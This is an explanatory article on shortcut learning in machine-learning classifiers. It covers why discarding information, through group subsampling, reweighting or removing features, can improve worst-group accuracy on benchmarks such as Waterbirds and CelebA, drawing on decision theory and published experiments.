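# Discarding information to stop machine learning systems from using shortcuts

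## Why would throwing information away ever help?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning system relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but that its designers do not want it to use. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues cite image classifiers that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays by relying on hospital-specific metal tokens, or on signs that a doctor had already treated the disease. Such a system can do well in testing and then fail at another hospital.

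Some remedies discard information on purpose. Engineers delete some training examples, hide part of each input, or remove a feature from the numbers the system computes internally. This seems odd, because a well-known proof in decision theory shows that free information never hurts.

### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a familiar test case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made its images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a classifier can get 95% of the training images right from the background alone.

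The bird's appearance is the core feature, meaning that the designers want the classifier to learn its link to the label. The background is the shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the shortcut in a model back to a spurious correlation in the data. That correlation can be perfect. If every waterbird in the training set sat on water, the labels would not separate the bird from the background, and the designers could identify the core feature only from their knowledge of the task.

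Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters with the lowest average loss over all the training examples, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. A low average can hide poor performance on a small set of examples, so researchers also split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, contains 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

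Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks with ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is words like "never", which are correlated with contradiction.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
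|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 (entailment with a negation word) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Those were small models trained for one task each, but models trained on far broader data still had the problem in mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 124 kinds of spurious correlation in questions about images, and the best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The benchmark started from questions that one such model, GPT-4o, had got wrong, so the score is evidence that the failure exists in large models but doesn't measure how common it is.

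### What "incentive" means here

Researchers often write that a system has an incentive to use a shortcut, meaning that using the feature lowers the loss or, for a system trained on rewards, raises the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. It calls an observation "material" if the best payoff that any decision rule could reach is lower without the observation than with it. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades, assuming that the quality of an applicant's high school affects grades and gender does not. Under that assumption, the high school is material and gender is not.

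Whether a shortcut matters depends on the test data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models, relying on a spurious feature can improve test performance as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In those cases, a training procedure designed to reduce the loss is working as intended when it learns the shortcut.

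### Why free information should never hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

Suppose you must choose one of several acts and can first learn, for free, which of several possible findings is true. If you choose now, you pick the single act that does best on average over all the findings, whereas if you look first, you pick the best act for each finding. Schwarz summarizes the argument in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*: the average of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the average.

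Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Here P is probability and EU is expected utility, the payoff averaged over the possibilities. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain why this holds with an analogy in which the US government can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The state-by-state scheme cannot do worse in total, since it does at least as well in every state.

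*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) gives a numerical example. The chance of rain is 20%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and going without is worth 0 either way. Without further information, carrying the umbrella has an expected value of −0.2, so you leave it at home and get 0. Suppose you can also check a barometer. If it has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 2.8. If it has not, the chance is 15% and you still leave the umbrella at home. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen, so checking it is worth 2.8/16, or 0.175 a day. If the barometer never changed your decision, checking it would be worth 0, which is no worse than not checking.

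Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, compared whole sources of information, which statisticians call experiments. One source is a "garbling" of another if you can produce it by adding noise to the other's output. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his theorem that every Bayesian decision maker, with any prior beliefs and any loss function, weakly prefers the original to the garbled version. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains why with a short simulation argument. Anyone who has the original can garble it privately and then act as someone with only the garbled version would.

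A picture with the background painted out is a garbling of the full picture, so removing the background cannot raise the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on a known, fixed distribution. If removing it does help, one of the theorem's premises has failed, and there are four that can fail.

### When the distribution shifts

Good's proof uses one set of probabilities throughout. A classifier gets its probabilities from the training data, and a small example shows what happens when they are wrong.

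Suppose a label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In training, a shortcut feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and a core feature agrees 80% of the time, and the two features are independent given the label. A rule has to choose between them only when they disagree. The shortcut is right and the core feature wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the reverse happens with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The shortcut is therefore right in about 83% of disagreements, so the most accurate rule always follows it and scores 95%. The core feature is not material in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because the best accuracy without it is still 95%, while the best accuracy without the shortcut is 80%. But the 95% rule is always wrong on the groups where the shortcut and the label disagree.

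When the classifier is deployed where the shortcut agrees with a share q of the labels, the shortcut rule's accuracy is q. The rule that uses only the core feature is 80% accurate whatever q is, so discarding the shortcut helps only when q is below 0.80. It raises accuracy by 30 percentage points at q = 0.50 but lowers it by 10 at q = 0.90, even though the shortcut's correlation with the label is weaker than in training in both cases.

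How far q must fall before the feature counts as spurious depends partly on the definition. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core features as those whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and spurious features as those whose distribution changes. Under this definition, any q other than 0.95 makes the feature spurious, though it can still be well worth keeping. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) more strictly requires a spurious feature to add information about the label beyond the core feature in training and add none in deployment, which in this example means q = 0.50 exactly.

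Designers who knew q would have no reason to discard information. They would follow the shortcut when q is above 0.80, follow the core feature when q is between 0.20 and 0.80, and predict the opposite of the shortcut when q is below 0.20. Even a rough estimate would be enough. The shortcut rule's accuracy is q, so someone whose average guess for q is above 0.80 should expect to do better by keeping the shortcut. Good's theorem still holds, provided it is applied to the distribution in use. The case for discarding arises when designers have no trustworthy estimate of q. If q could be anything, it could be 0.50, where the shortcut is pure noise and no rule can beat 80%. The core-only rule gets 80% at every value of q, so no other rule has a better worst case.

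Grünwald and Halpern proved in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring information can give the best worst-case result when nothing is known about how it relates to the outcome. In their example, a doctor who must decide between flu and tuberculosis learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how common each disease is overall but not how either varies by neighborhood. If one disease has an overall probability of one third, a doctor who ignores the address and acts on the overall rates errs a third of the time, while one who prepares for the worst after each address ends up tossing a coin and errs half the time. Grünwald and Halpern grant that the worst case may not be the right thing to optimize. Their result also requires total ignorance of the link, but designers usually know something about it, which makes the choice harder.

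### When the learner picks the wrong solution

In Waterbirds, unlike in the 95%/80% example, anyone who can see the bird clearly does not need the background, even in the training set. *Large Learning Rates* describes a common class of tasks like this, in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly but is harder to learn than an imperfect shortcut. An ideal learner would have no incentive to use the background in Waterbirds, but real networks use it anyway. So the theorem's other assumption, that the decision maker draws the right conclusions from the data, must be false for these networks.

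Shortcuts are a problem partly because networks can learn them first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) includes a proof that, early in training, a simplified network learns a frequent spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious feature has a stronger signal, and that the spurious feature dominates the output. Large networks then have enough capacity to fit the exceptions one by one, without learning a rule that works on new pictures. This happened with the Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained, which classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but got only 60% right in its worst group of new pictures.

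Izmailov and colleagues traced much of the problem to the network's last layer, which weights the features that earlier layers extract. Their ERM network reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. When they kept its earlier layers and retrained only the last one on held-out pictures with equal numbers from every group, that figure rose to 91.1%. The network had extracted the bird's features well enough but gave them too little weight. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a shortcut, because the network has already learned the core feature, but it also means that reweighting may be enough, without discarding anything from the representation.

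Small samples cause a related problem even for learners that follow Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Halpern showed that someone who starts from a conventional "noninformative" prior, chosen for convenience rather than belief, can predict worse after a few observations than someone who ignores the feature, judged by worst-case performance. This disadvantage shrinks as they collect more data.

### When someone adapts, or a norm forbids it

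Ahmed and Salow stress that in Good's proof the act of looking must not affect anything that the payoff depends on. Schwarz describes a case in which looking does not help. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence, and has put $1 in that one. Someone offers you a note, 90% reliable, naming the box with the money. You get the dollar for certain if you ignore the note, but expect only 90 cents if you follow it. This verdict depends on causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about. Schurz rejects such cases because he thinks that advice about what to choose presupposes that nobody has fixed the choice in advance. In machine learning, using a feature can change what the payoff depends on even if nobody has predicted the choice. Applicants who find out that a screening model favors long essays will write longer ones, and essay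 length then loses the link to quality that made it useful.

A norm against using certain information is a different kind of reason to discard it. In Schurz's example, a factory is hiring for a job that takes physical strength. An applicant's sex is statistically informative, but anti-discrimination rules forbid using it. The mathematics still holds, but the payoff the employer is maximizing leaves out something that matters, which the employer could in principle include. Schurz recommends gathering more information by testing strength directly, after which an applicant's sex adds no further information. He concedes that the conflict returns when the employer cannot measure the relevant qualities. Deleting the forbidden column may also achieve little. In Everitt and colleagues' grade example, race is not an input to the predictor, but it affects which high school a student attends, so the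 best predictor's output still depends on race through the school.

### Features the task cannot do without

All of this assumes that the task still makes sense without the shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, pointed out that this is untrue for many shortcuts in language. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a film review leaves the review as positive as before. But blanking out "not" in "the differential will not grow" makes it impossible to tell whether the sentence contradicts the one before it.

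They define two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has a different label would change that label to the one being studied. A director's name is low on both, so it is irrelevant to the label. A negation word has high necessity and low sufficiency, because a reader needs it to determine the label but also needs the words around it. Both features count as spurious on their definition, including the negation word, because a model that predicts "contradiction" from "not" alone is making a mistake.

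One of their synthetic tasks shows the difference. The input is a string of symbols, and the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 appears somewhere in the string, but not both. If half of the strings contain a 2, regardless of whether their first two symbols match, a classifier that cannot detect the 2 can only guess.

Joshi and colleagues also tested removal on real sentences, using a method that repeatedly edits a network's internal representation until a simple classifier can no longer detect the feature in it. When they removed a planted punctuation mark ("!!"), accuracy barely changed. When they removed the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which a reader needs, accuracy on the hardest group fell sharply. Removal therefore suits only irrelevant features. The negation words in MultiNLI, one of the three datasets Sagawa and colleagues used to test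 ERM, are also needed, so the model has to learn how they combine with their context.

### Where to make the cut

If a feature can safely be discarded, engineers can remove information in three places. They can remove training examples, for instance by deleting pictures in which bird and background match until the background no longer predicts the label. The classifier can still use the background in the remaining pictures, but training no longer rewards it for doing so. They can remove part of the input by painting over everything outside the bird's outline, both in training and in use, which hides the background unless something left in the picture reveals it. Or they can give the network the whole picture and remove information about the background from its internal representation, the list of numbers that its inner layers pass to the last one, so that this information can't affect the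 final decision.

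## Why can deleting training examples improve a classifier?

The standard way to delete examples is group-balanced subsampling. Engineers sort the training set into groups and delete examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. Then they train as usual on the remaining examples. Some papers call this method undersampling or subsetting.

In a training set of 1,000 examples, split equally between two labels, a shortcut might agree with the label 950 times. That makes two groups of 475 where they agree and two groups of 25 where they disagree. Subsampling keeps 25 examples from each group, leaving 100. The shortcut agrees with the label in exactly half of these, so it no longer predicts the label. Whether this is enough to stop a classifier from using the shortcut depends partly on how the data arose.

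Engineers can balance the groups without deleting anything, so balance alone cannot explain why deletion is worth the lost data. In reweighting, they keep all 1,000 examples and multiply each one's loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. Each of the 50 exceptions then counts 19 times as much as each of the other 950 examples. This makes the shortcut as useless as deletion does, and leaves the classifier ten times as many examples to learn the core feature from. An ideal learner would do at least as well with reweighting as with deletion, but large neural networks often do worse.

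### The cost of memorizing

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used reweighting to train networks of different widths on the CelebA hair-color task. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. Wider networks fitted every training example and made fewer errors on average, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while no model large enough to fit all the training data got below 42.4%.

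A model with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly is called overparameterized. Many different parameter settings fit the data perfectly, so the model's behavior on new examples depends on which setting training finds. Sagawa and colleagues analyzed this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its inputs are a core feature, a shortcut feature and a very large number of noise features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. Each example's noise pattern is almost perpendicular to every other example's. The classifier can therefore memorize a training example, meaning that it corrects its output on that example by putting weight on the example's noise pattern, with almost no effect on any other example.

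If engineers train such a classifier for long enough without penalizing large weights, it converges (up to scale) to the minimum-norm solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, ‖w‖², of all those that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin. Each memorized example adds a roughly constant amount to that sum, so training ends up at a solution that memorizes few examples.

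Now compare a classifier that uses only the shortcut with one that uses only the core feature. The first needs a single moderate weight on the shortcut to get the majority right, and then has to memorize the n_min examples where the shortcut is wrong. The second has a noisier feature to work with, so it has to memorize some constant fraction of all n examples. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, with high probability, there is a shortcut solution that satisfies the first of these bounds, while every core-only solution satisfies the second:

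‖w_shortcut‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²

‖w_core‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²

Here σ² measures the size of the noise patterns and the γs are positive constants. When the minority is a small enough part of the data, the shortcut solution has the lower norm.

Suppose the core feature gives the right label 80% of the time. On the full 1,000 examples, a classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorize 50 examples, and one that uses the core feature has to memorize about 200. On the 100 examples left after subsampling, the shortcut classifier still has to memorize 50, but the core classifier has to memorize only about 20.

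Reweighting the training examples doesn't change the minimum-norm solution. That solution is also the max-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side, so those examples alone determine where the boundary goes. Counting an example 19 times doesn't change its distance from the boundary, so training with or without the weights produces the same classifier. Subsampling can remove some of the nearest examples, and then the boundary moves.

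The formal theorem assumes fairly extreme data, in which the majority outnumbers the minority by at least 2,000 to one and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. Under these conditions, a classifier with enough noise features gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features, the reweighted classifier can't memorize examples, and it gets less than a quarter of its worst group wrong.

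On real data the imbalance can be milder. Subsampling CelebA leaves four groups of 1,387 pictures each, which together make up 3.4% of the training set. A wide network trained on those pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, which was the narrowest network. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%, but both were about twice that of a standard network trained on all of CelebA without balancing.

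Sagawa and colleagues point out that their analysis assumes models use the shortcut because it is less noisy than the core feature. In other tasks, the core feature may be perfectly accurate but complicated, and models may use the shortcut for that reason. The second explanation fits Waterbirds better.

### Larger groups have more outliers

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) also studies max-margin linear classifiers, but its explanation doesn't rely on noise features. If a rubber band were stretched around each class's training points, the max-margin boundary would run midway between the two bands. Its position therefore depends on the outermost points, and a larger sample usually has more extreme ones.

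How much more extreme the highest value becomes with more draws depends on the distribution. The highest of 475 draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution is on average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.0 for 25 draws. For a uniform distribution, which has hard limits, the figures are 1.7 and 1.6.

The effect is easiest to see with a single feature and one class much larger than the other. The boundary is then the midpoint between the highest point of the lower class and the lowest point of the upper class. If the lower class is the larger one, its highest point is higher, which moves the midpoint toward the smaller class and causes more errors on that class. Deleting examples from the larger class until both are the same size moves the midpoint back to roughly where it should be.

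When data contains a shortcut, the classes can be equal in size while the groups inside them are not, and this imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. If a large group extends further than a small group by more than the distance between their centers, all the outermost points belong to large groups. The classifier then converges to the boundary it would have learned without the small groups, which relies on the shortcut. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved this for data with Gaussian-type tails and showed that subsampling then lowers the worst-group error.

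For uniform data, ordinary training provably converges to a boundary that ignores the shortcut, so deletion is unnecessary. It can even hurt when two uniform classes differ in size, because there is a fixed chance that the boundary learned from the subsample is further from the ideal one than the boundary learned from all the data. The theorems also cover some distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian, such as the exponential, but not those with the heaviest tails, such as the Pareto.

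They tested the idea on features from a network fine-tuned on Waterbirds or CelebA, compressed to four numbers per picture. Balancing the training data for a linear classifier on those four numbers raised its worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear classifier with only four inputs can memorize almost none of the thousands of pictures, which favors the outlier explanation over the memorization one. But the network that produced the features was trained on the full, unbalanced data and may have memorized examples during that training. The direct evidence about tails is also weak, since it consists of plots in which the groups do not look uniform.

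### What happens with careful tuning

Both explanations concern linear classifiers trained to convergence without regularization. If they carry over to deep networks, reweighting should regain its effect when engineers penalize large weights or stop training early.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model has to label online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group. With well-chosen settings, group subsampling and group reweighting did almost equally well, averaging 78.8% and 78.4% worst-group accuracy. When the researchers ruled out early stopping and allowed only a weak penalty on large weights, subsampling lost 1.5 points and reweighting lost 12.

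Reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Reweighting draws minority examples repeatedly, so a run that stops early has used most of the minority examples but only some of the majority examples. In practice, then, deletion is useful mainly because it is fast and hard to get wrong. In one comparison, a pass through the subsampled data took 5 minutes, compared with 33 for reweighting.

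Ordinary training also reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in these experiments, far above the 60.0% reported in Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' 2019 paper, and subsampling added only 3.6 points. Idrissi and colleagues had picked every method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. When they picked settings by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points and subsampling lost 10.4. Both methods are therefore likely to do much worse without group labels for at least a validation set.

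### Could a better method use the deleted data?

Even if ordinary training misuses the majority examples, a better algorithm might learn something useful from them. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, studied how much any algorithm could gain. They measured each algorithm's excess risk, its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier, on test data where the majority and the minority are equally common. They looked for the algorithm with the lowest worst-case excess risk over a class of data distributions.

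In their first setting the majority and the minority are simply the two classes. They proved that the worst-case excess risk of any algorithm is at least

1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

The size of the majority does not appear in this formula. Classifying an input requires estimating which of the two classes is more common at that point, and even unlimited majority data would determine only one class's distribution, leaving the other uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues also showed that a simple method matches this rate up to a constant. The method subsamples the data, divides the range of inputs into about n_min^(1/3) bins, and predicts the more common label in each bin.

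The proof assumes a single input feature between 0 and 1, distributions that change gradually along it, and a learner that knows which group each example belongs to. It also describes only how fast error falls as the number of minority examples grows. With 56 minority examples, as in Waterbirds, the formula guarantees only that the excess error is at least 0.04 percentage points, so one method can beat another by ten points on a real dataset without contradicting the proof.

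Their second setting allows the majority to be useful. Here the same rule links inputs to labels in both groups, but the groups may occupy different regions of the input space. If every majority input lies between 0 and 0.5 and every minority input lies between 0.5 and 1, the majority examples tell the learner almost nothing about the labels in the minority's half. The overlap τ runs from 0 in that case to 1 when the groups have identical inputs, and the bound becomes

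1 / (200 · (n_min · (2 − τ) + n_maj · τ)^(1/3))

The expression inside the brackets acts as an effective sample size. With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, it is 100 when the groups don't overlap, which is also the number of examples subsampling would leave. It rises to 550 at an overlap of one half and to 1,000 when the groups are identical. So subsampling is only known to be optimal when the overlap is small, and a method can also beat it by using known structure in how the groups differ. Chatterji and colleagues consider high overlap unlikely in real datasets. Known structure seems more plausible. For example, pictures of landbirds on land and on water show the same kind of bird, so a network that can separate bird from background can learn about one group from the other.

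One test of the prediction trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures. Adding dog pictures raised accuracy by about 6 points, even for methods designed to cope with imbalance. Adding cat pictures helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

They also collected published results for subsampling and its best competitor. The first two rows of the table show overall test accuracy on artificially unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. The other rows, from Idrissi and colleagues, show worst-group accuracy.

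| Dataset | Best other method | Subsampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 87.8% | 84.6% | −3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, unbalanced | 59.5% | 53.1% | −6.4 |
| CelebA | 86.9% | 85.6% | −1.3 |
| Waterbirds | 87.6% | 89.1% | +1.5 |
| CivilComments | 72.0% | 71.8% | −0.2 |
| MultiNLI | 78.0% | 68.9% | −9.1 |

Subsampling failed most clearly on MultiNLI, where it barely beat ordinary training, which scored 67.6%. The best method on that dataset was group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which keeps all the data and continually shifts weight toward whichever group currently has the highest loss.

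Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI is too weak to justify equalizing the six groups, which means deleting about 96% of the data. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut helps with a small part of the dataset, and a network has to learn other features anyway to do well on the rest. Their explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the other rows, where subsampling comes close to the best method or beats it when the shortcut works for most of the dataset.

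### Balancing the classes instead

Group-balanced subsampling requires someone to label the shortcut in every training example. An alternative that needs only the ordinary class labels is to delete examples until the classes are the same size. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that this helps on CelebA but hurts on Waterbirds.

Deleting examples to balance the classes affects CelebA and Waterbirds differently because of their group sizes. In CelebA, the rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Deleting people who are not blond keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the larger class also contains a rare group, the 184 landbirds on water. Deleting landbirds until there are as many as waterbirds leaves about 56 of those 184. The background still matches the bird in 95%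 of the remaining pictures, so the classifier can still use it as a shortcut.

Keeping all the data and showing the smaller class more often can fail in long training runs. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy first rose and then collapsed to about the level of training without any balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the few minority examples, which the network sees repeatedly. They also combined the two methods, deleting part of the larger class and showing the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. This combination beat either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but deletion alone was better on CelebA.

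### Deleting only the harmful examples

Random deletion is equally likely to remove any majority example in a group, but some may harm the classifier far more than others. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that looks for the harmful examples and deletes only those. It needs group labels for a validation set but not for the training set.

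One method first trains a network on all the training data. It then uses the network's gradients, which show how small changes in the parameters would change the outputs, to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the network's confidence in the right answer on each validation example. Each training example's score is the average of these effects within each validation group, combined across groups with more weight on those with higher loss. A negative score means that the example makes the network do worse on the high-loss groups. The method deletes every example with a negative score and trains a new network on the rest.

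One test of the targeted method trained a classifier to tell young people from old in CelebA pictures, with gender as the shortcut. Balancing the groups would have meant deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 pictures, but the targeted method needed to delete only about 10,000. It reached 75.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.5% for subsampling and 56.7% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, it reached 76.0%, compared with 67.8% for subsampling, so most of the gap in the earlier table seems to come from deleting useful examples along with harmful ones.

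Many of the pictures with the worst scores were mislabeled, such as young people with platinum blond hair tagged as having gray hair. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing errors rather than weakening the shortcut. The two effects are hard to separate because a mislabeled picture can also strengthen a false correlation. Jain and colleagues also deleted whole categories that scored badly, such as all pictures labeled both "young" and "gray hair". Removing five such categories raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, about as much as full balancing did.

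Choosing examples without group labels is riskier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* compares several ways to pick 10% of the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 62.2% with a random 10% and 92.7% with a random 10% balanced by group, so the improvement comes from which pictures remain, not from having fewer of them.

A common approach is to choose which pictures to keep by scoring each one on how large the network's errors on it are. However, pictures whose backgrounds match the bird get low error scores, so they count as easy. On Waterbirds, keeping the easiest 10% gave only 39.9%, while keeping the hardest 10% gave 88.1%. On another image dataset, MetaShift, keeping the hardest 10% gave 35.2%, far below the 66.0% from a random choice. The paper's own method trains one network to pick up the shortcut and a second to learn what the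 first one missed, then scores each picture separately on both. Without group labels, this method reached 91.9% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on MetaShift.

All of these methods train a new network after the deletion. Engineers can avoid retraining by using approximate methods, developed for privacy requests, that adjust a trained network to resemble one trained without certain examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested such methods on networks that had learned a shortcut from a few planted examples. The shortcut remained, so deletion is dependable only if the network never trains on those examples.

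### Stopping short of balance

Subsampling usually aims for groups of exactly equal size, but the arguments above don't show that this is the best mix. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, tested whether it is, using a mathematical model with one core and one shortcut feature, both Gaussian and equally informative. They calculated the accuracy, averaged over the four groups, that each possible mix of the groups would produce. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixes scored at least 91.8%.

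Real networks behaved similarly. Pan and colleagues trained a network on each of 343 mixes for each of four datasets, variants of Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a set of car pictures. The best mixes did not cluster around the balanced one, and some beat it. This is probably because accuracy changes smoothly with the mix, so it hardly changes across a broad region around the best point.

The paper also derives a formula for the change to a given mix that raises accuracy fastest, and uses it to choose a target for subsampling. On one unbalanced version of Waterbirds, subsampling to that target gave 84.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.7% for subsampling to equal groups. That is a small gain from a single starting mix. The paper also lists an average group accuracy of 77.7% for the balanced version, which must be an error, because an average cannot be lower than the worst group's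 accuracy.

If moderate imbalance is harmless, engineers can keep more of their data. Deleting only until the shortcut agrees with the label 75% of the time would leave 200 of the 1,000 examples instead of 100. Pan and colleagues do not show how much imbalance is harmless to the worst group, since their formula maximizes the average over groups and their main analysis covers only one shortcut with two values. In their training mixes, the shortcut agreed with the label in at most 87.5% of the examples of either class, so none was as imbalanced as the original Waterbirds.

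## When does balancing the data leave the shortcut in place?

Subsampling and reweighting aim at the same target, a dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call this target a jointly balanced distribution and define it as

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

Here X is the input, Y is the label, Z is the shortcut feature and P is the original distribution. The fraction weights each group. In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, the weight is 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, for the larger groups and 0.25/0.025, or 10, for the smaller ones.

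Under Q, the shortcut alone gives no information about the label. But a classifier receives the whole input, and the shortcut may still help predict the label when combined with other parts of that input. Whether it does depends on how the data arose.

### Why balancing is not the same as removing a cause

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. If the label and the shortcut are correlated but neither causes the other, the graph contains a hidden common cause with an arrow to both. Designers want data from a world without that hidden link, but Schrouff and colleagues proved that joint balancing does not, in general, provide it.

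Suppose the task is to predict whether readers will rate a product review as helpful. There are 400 reviews, half of them well written, and each carries marker A or marker B. Quality and marker are unrelated, so there are 100 reviews of each combination. Readers rate these numbers as helpful:

| | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Good reviews | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Bad reviews | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

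Of the reviews with marker A, 140 are therefore rated helpful and 60 unhelpful, and the numbers are reversed for marker B. Subsampling keeps 60 reviews from each of the four groups, after which the marker no longer predicts the rating. But most of the deleted A reviews were good and most of the deleted B reviews were bad. On average, good reviews now make up about 40% of the reviews with marker A and 60% of those with marker B, so balancing has created a link between marker and quality. The best classifier still uses the marker, because a good review in the balanced set is rated helpful 79% of the time with marker A and 70% of the time with marker B.

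This problem arises because quality is a cause of the rating. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the causation runs the other way, because the digit determines the pixels. Among pictures with the same label, the shape of the digit is then unrelated to the shortcut, and deleting pictures at random within each group doesn't change that.

### Four tasks

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on four tasks. In three of them, a network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the shortcut was a band of red or blue noise across the top of the picture. The fourth used Amazon reviews, and the shortcut was a marker attached to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". The table shows results for networks trained on balanced data and tested on data with no association between label and shortcut.

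| Task | Accuracy on the training distribution | Test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, color as the shortcut | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, with a second hidden factor | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, with color entangled with the label | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing the data worked in the first digit task, where worst-group accuracy was 38.0% without it. The network also stopped encoding the color. A classifier trained to read the color from the network's internal representation was right 99.6% of the time before balancing and 48.6% afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

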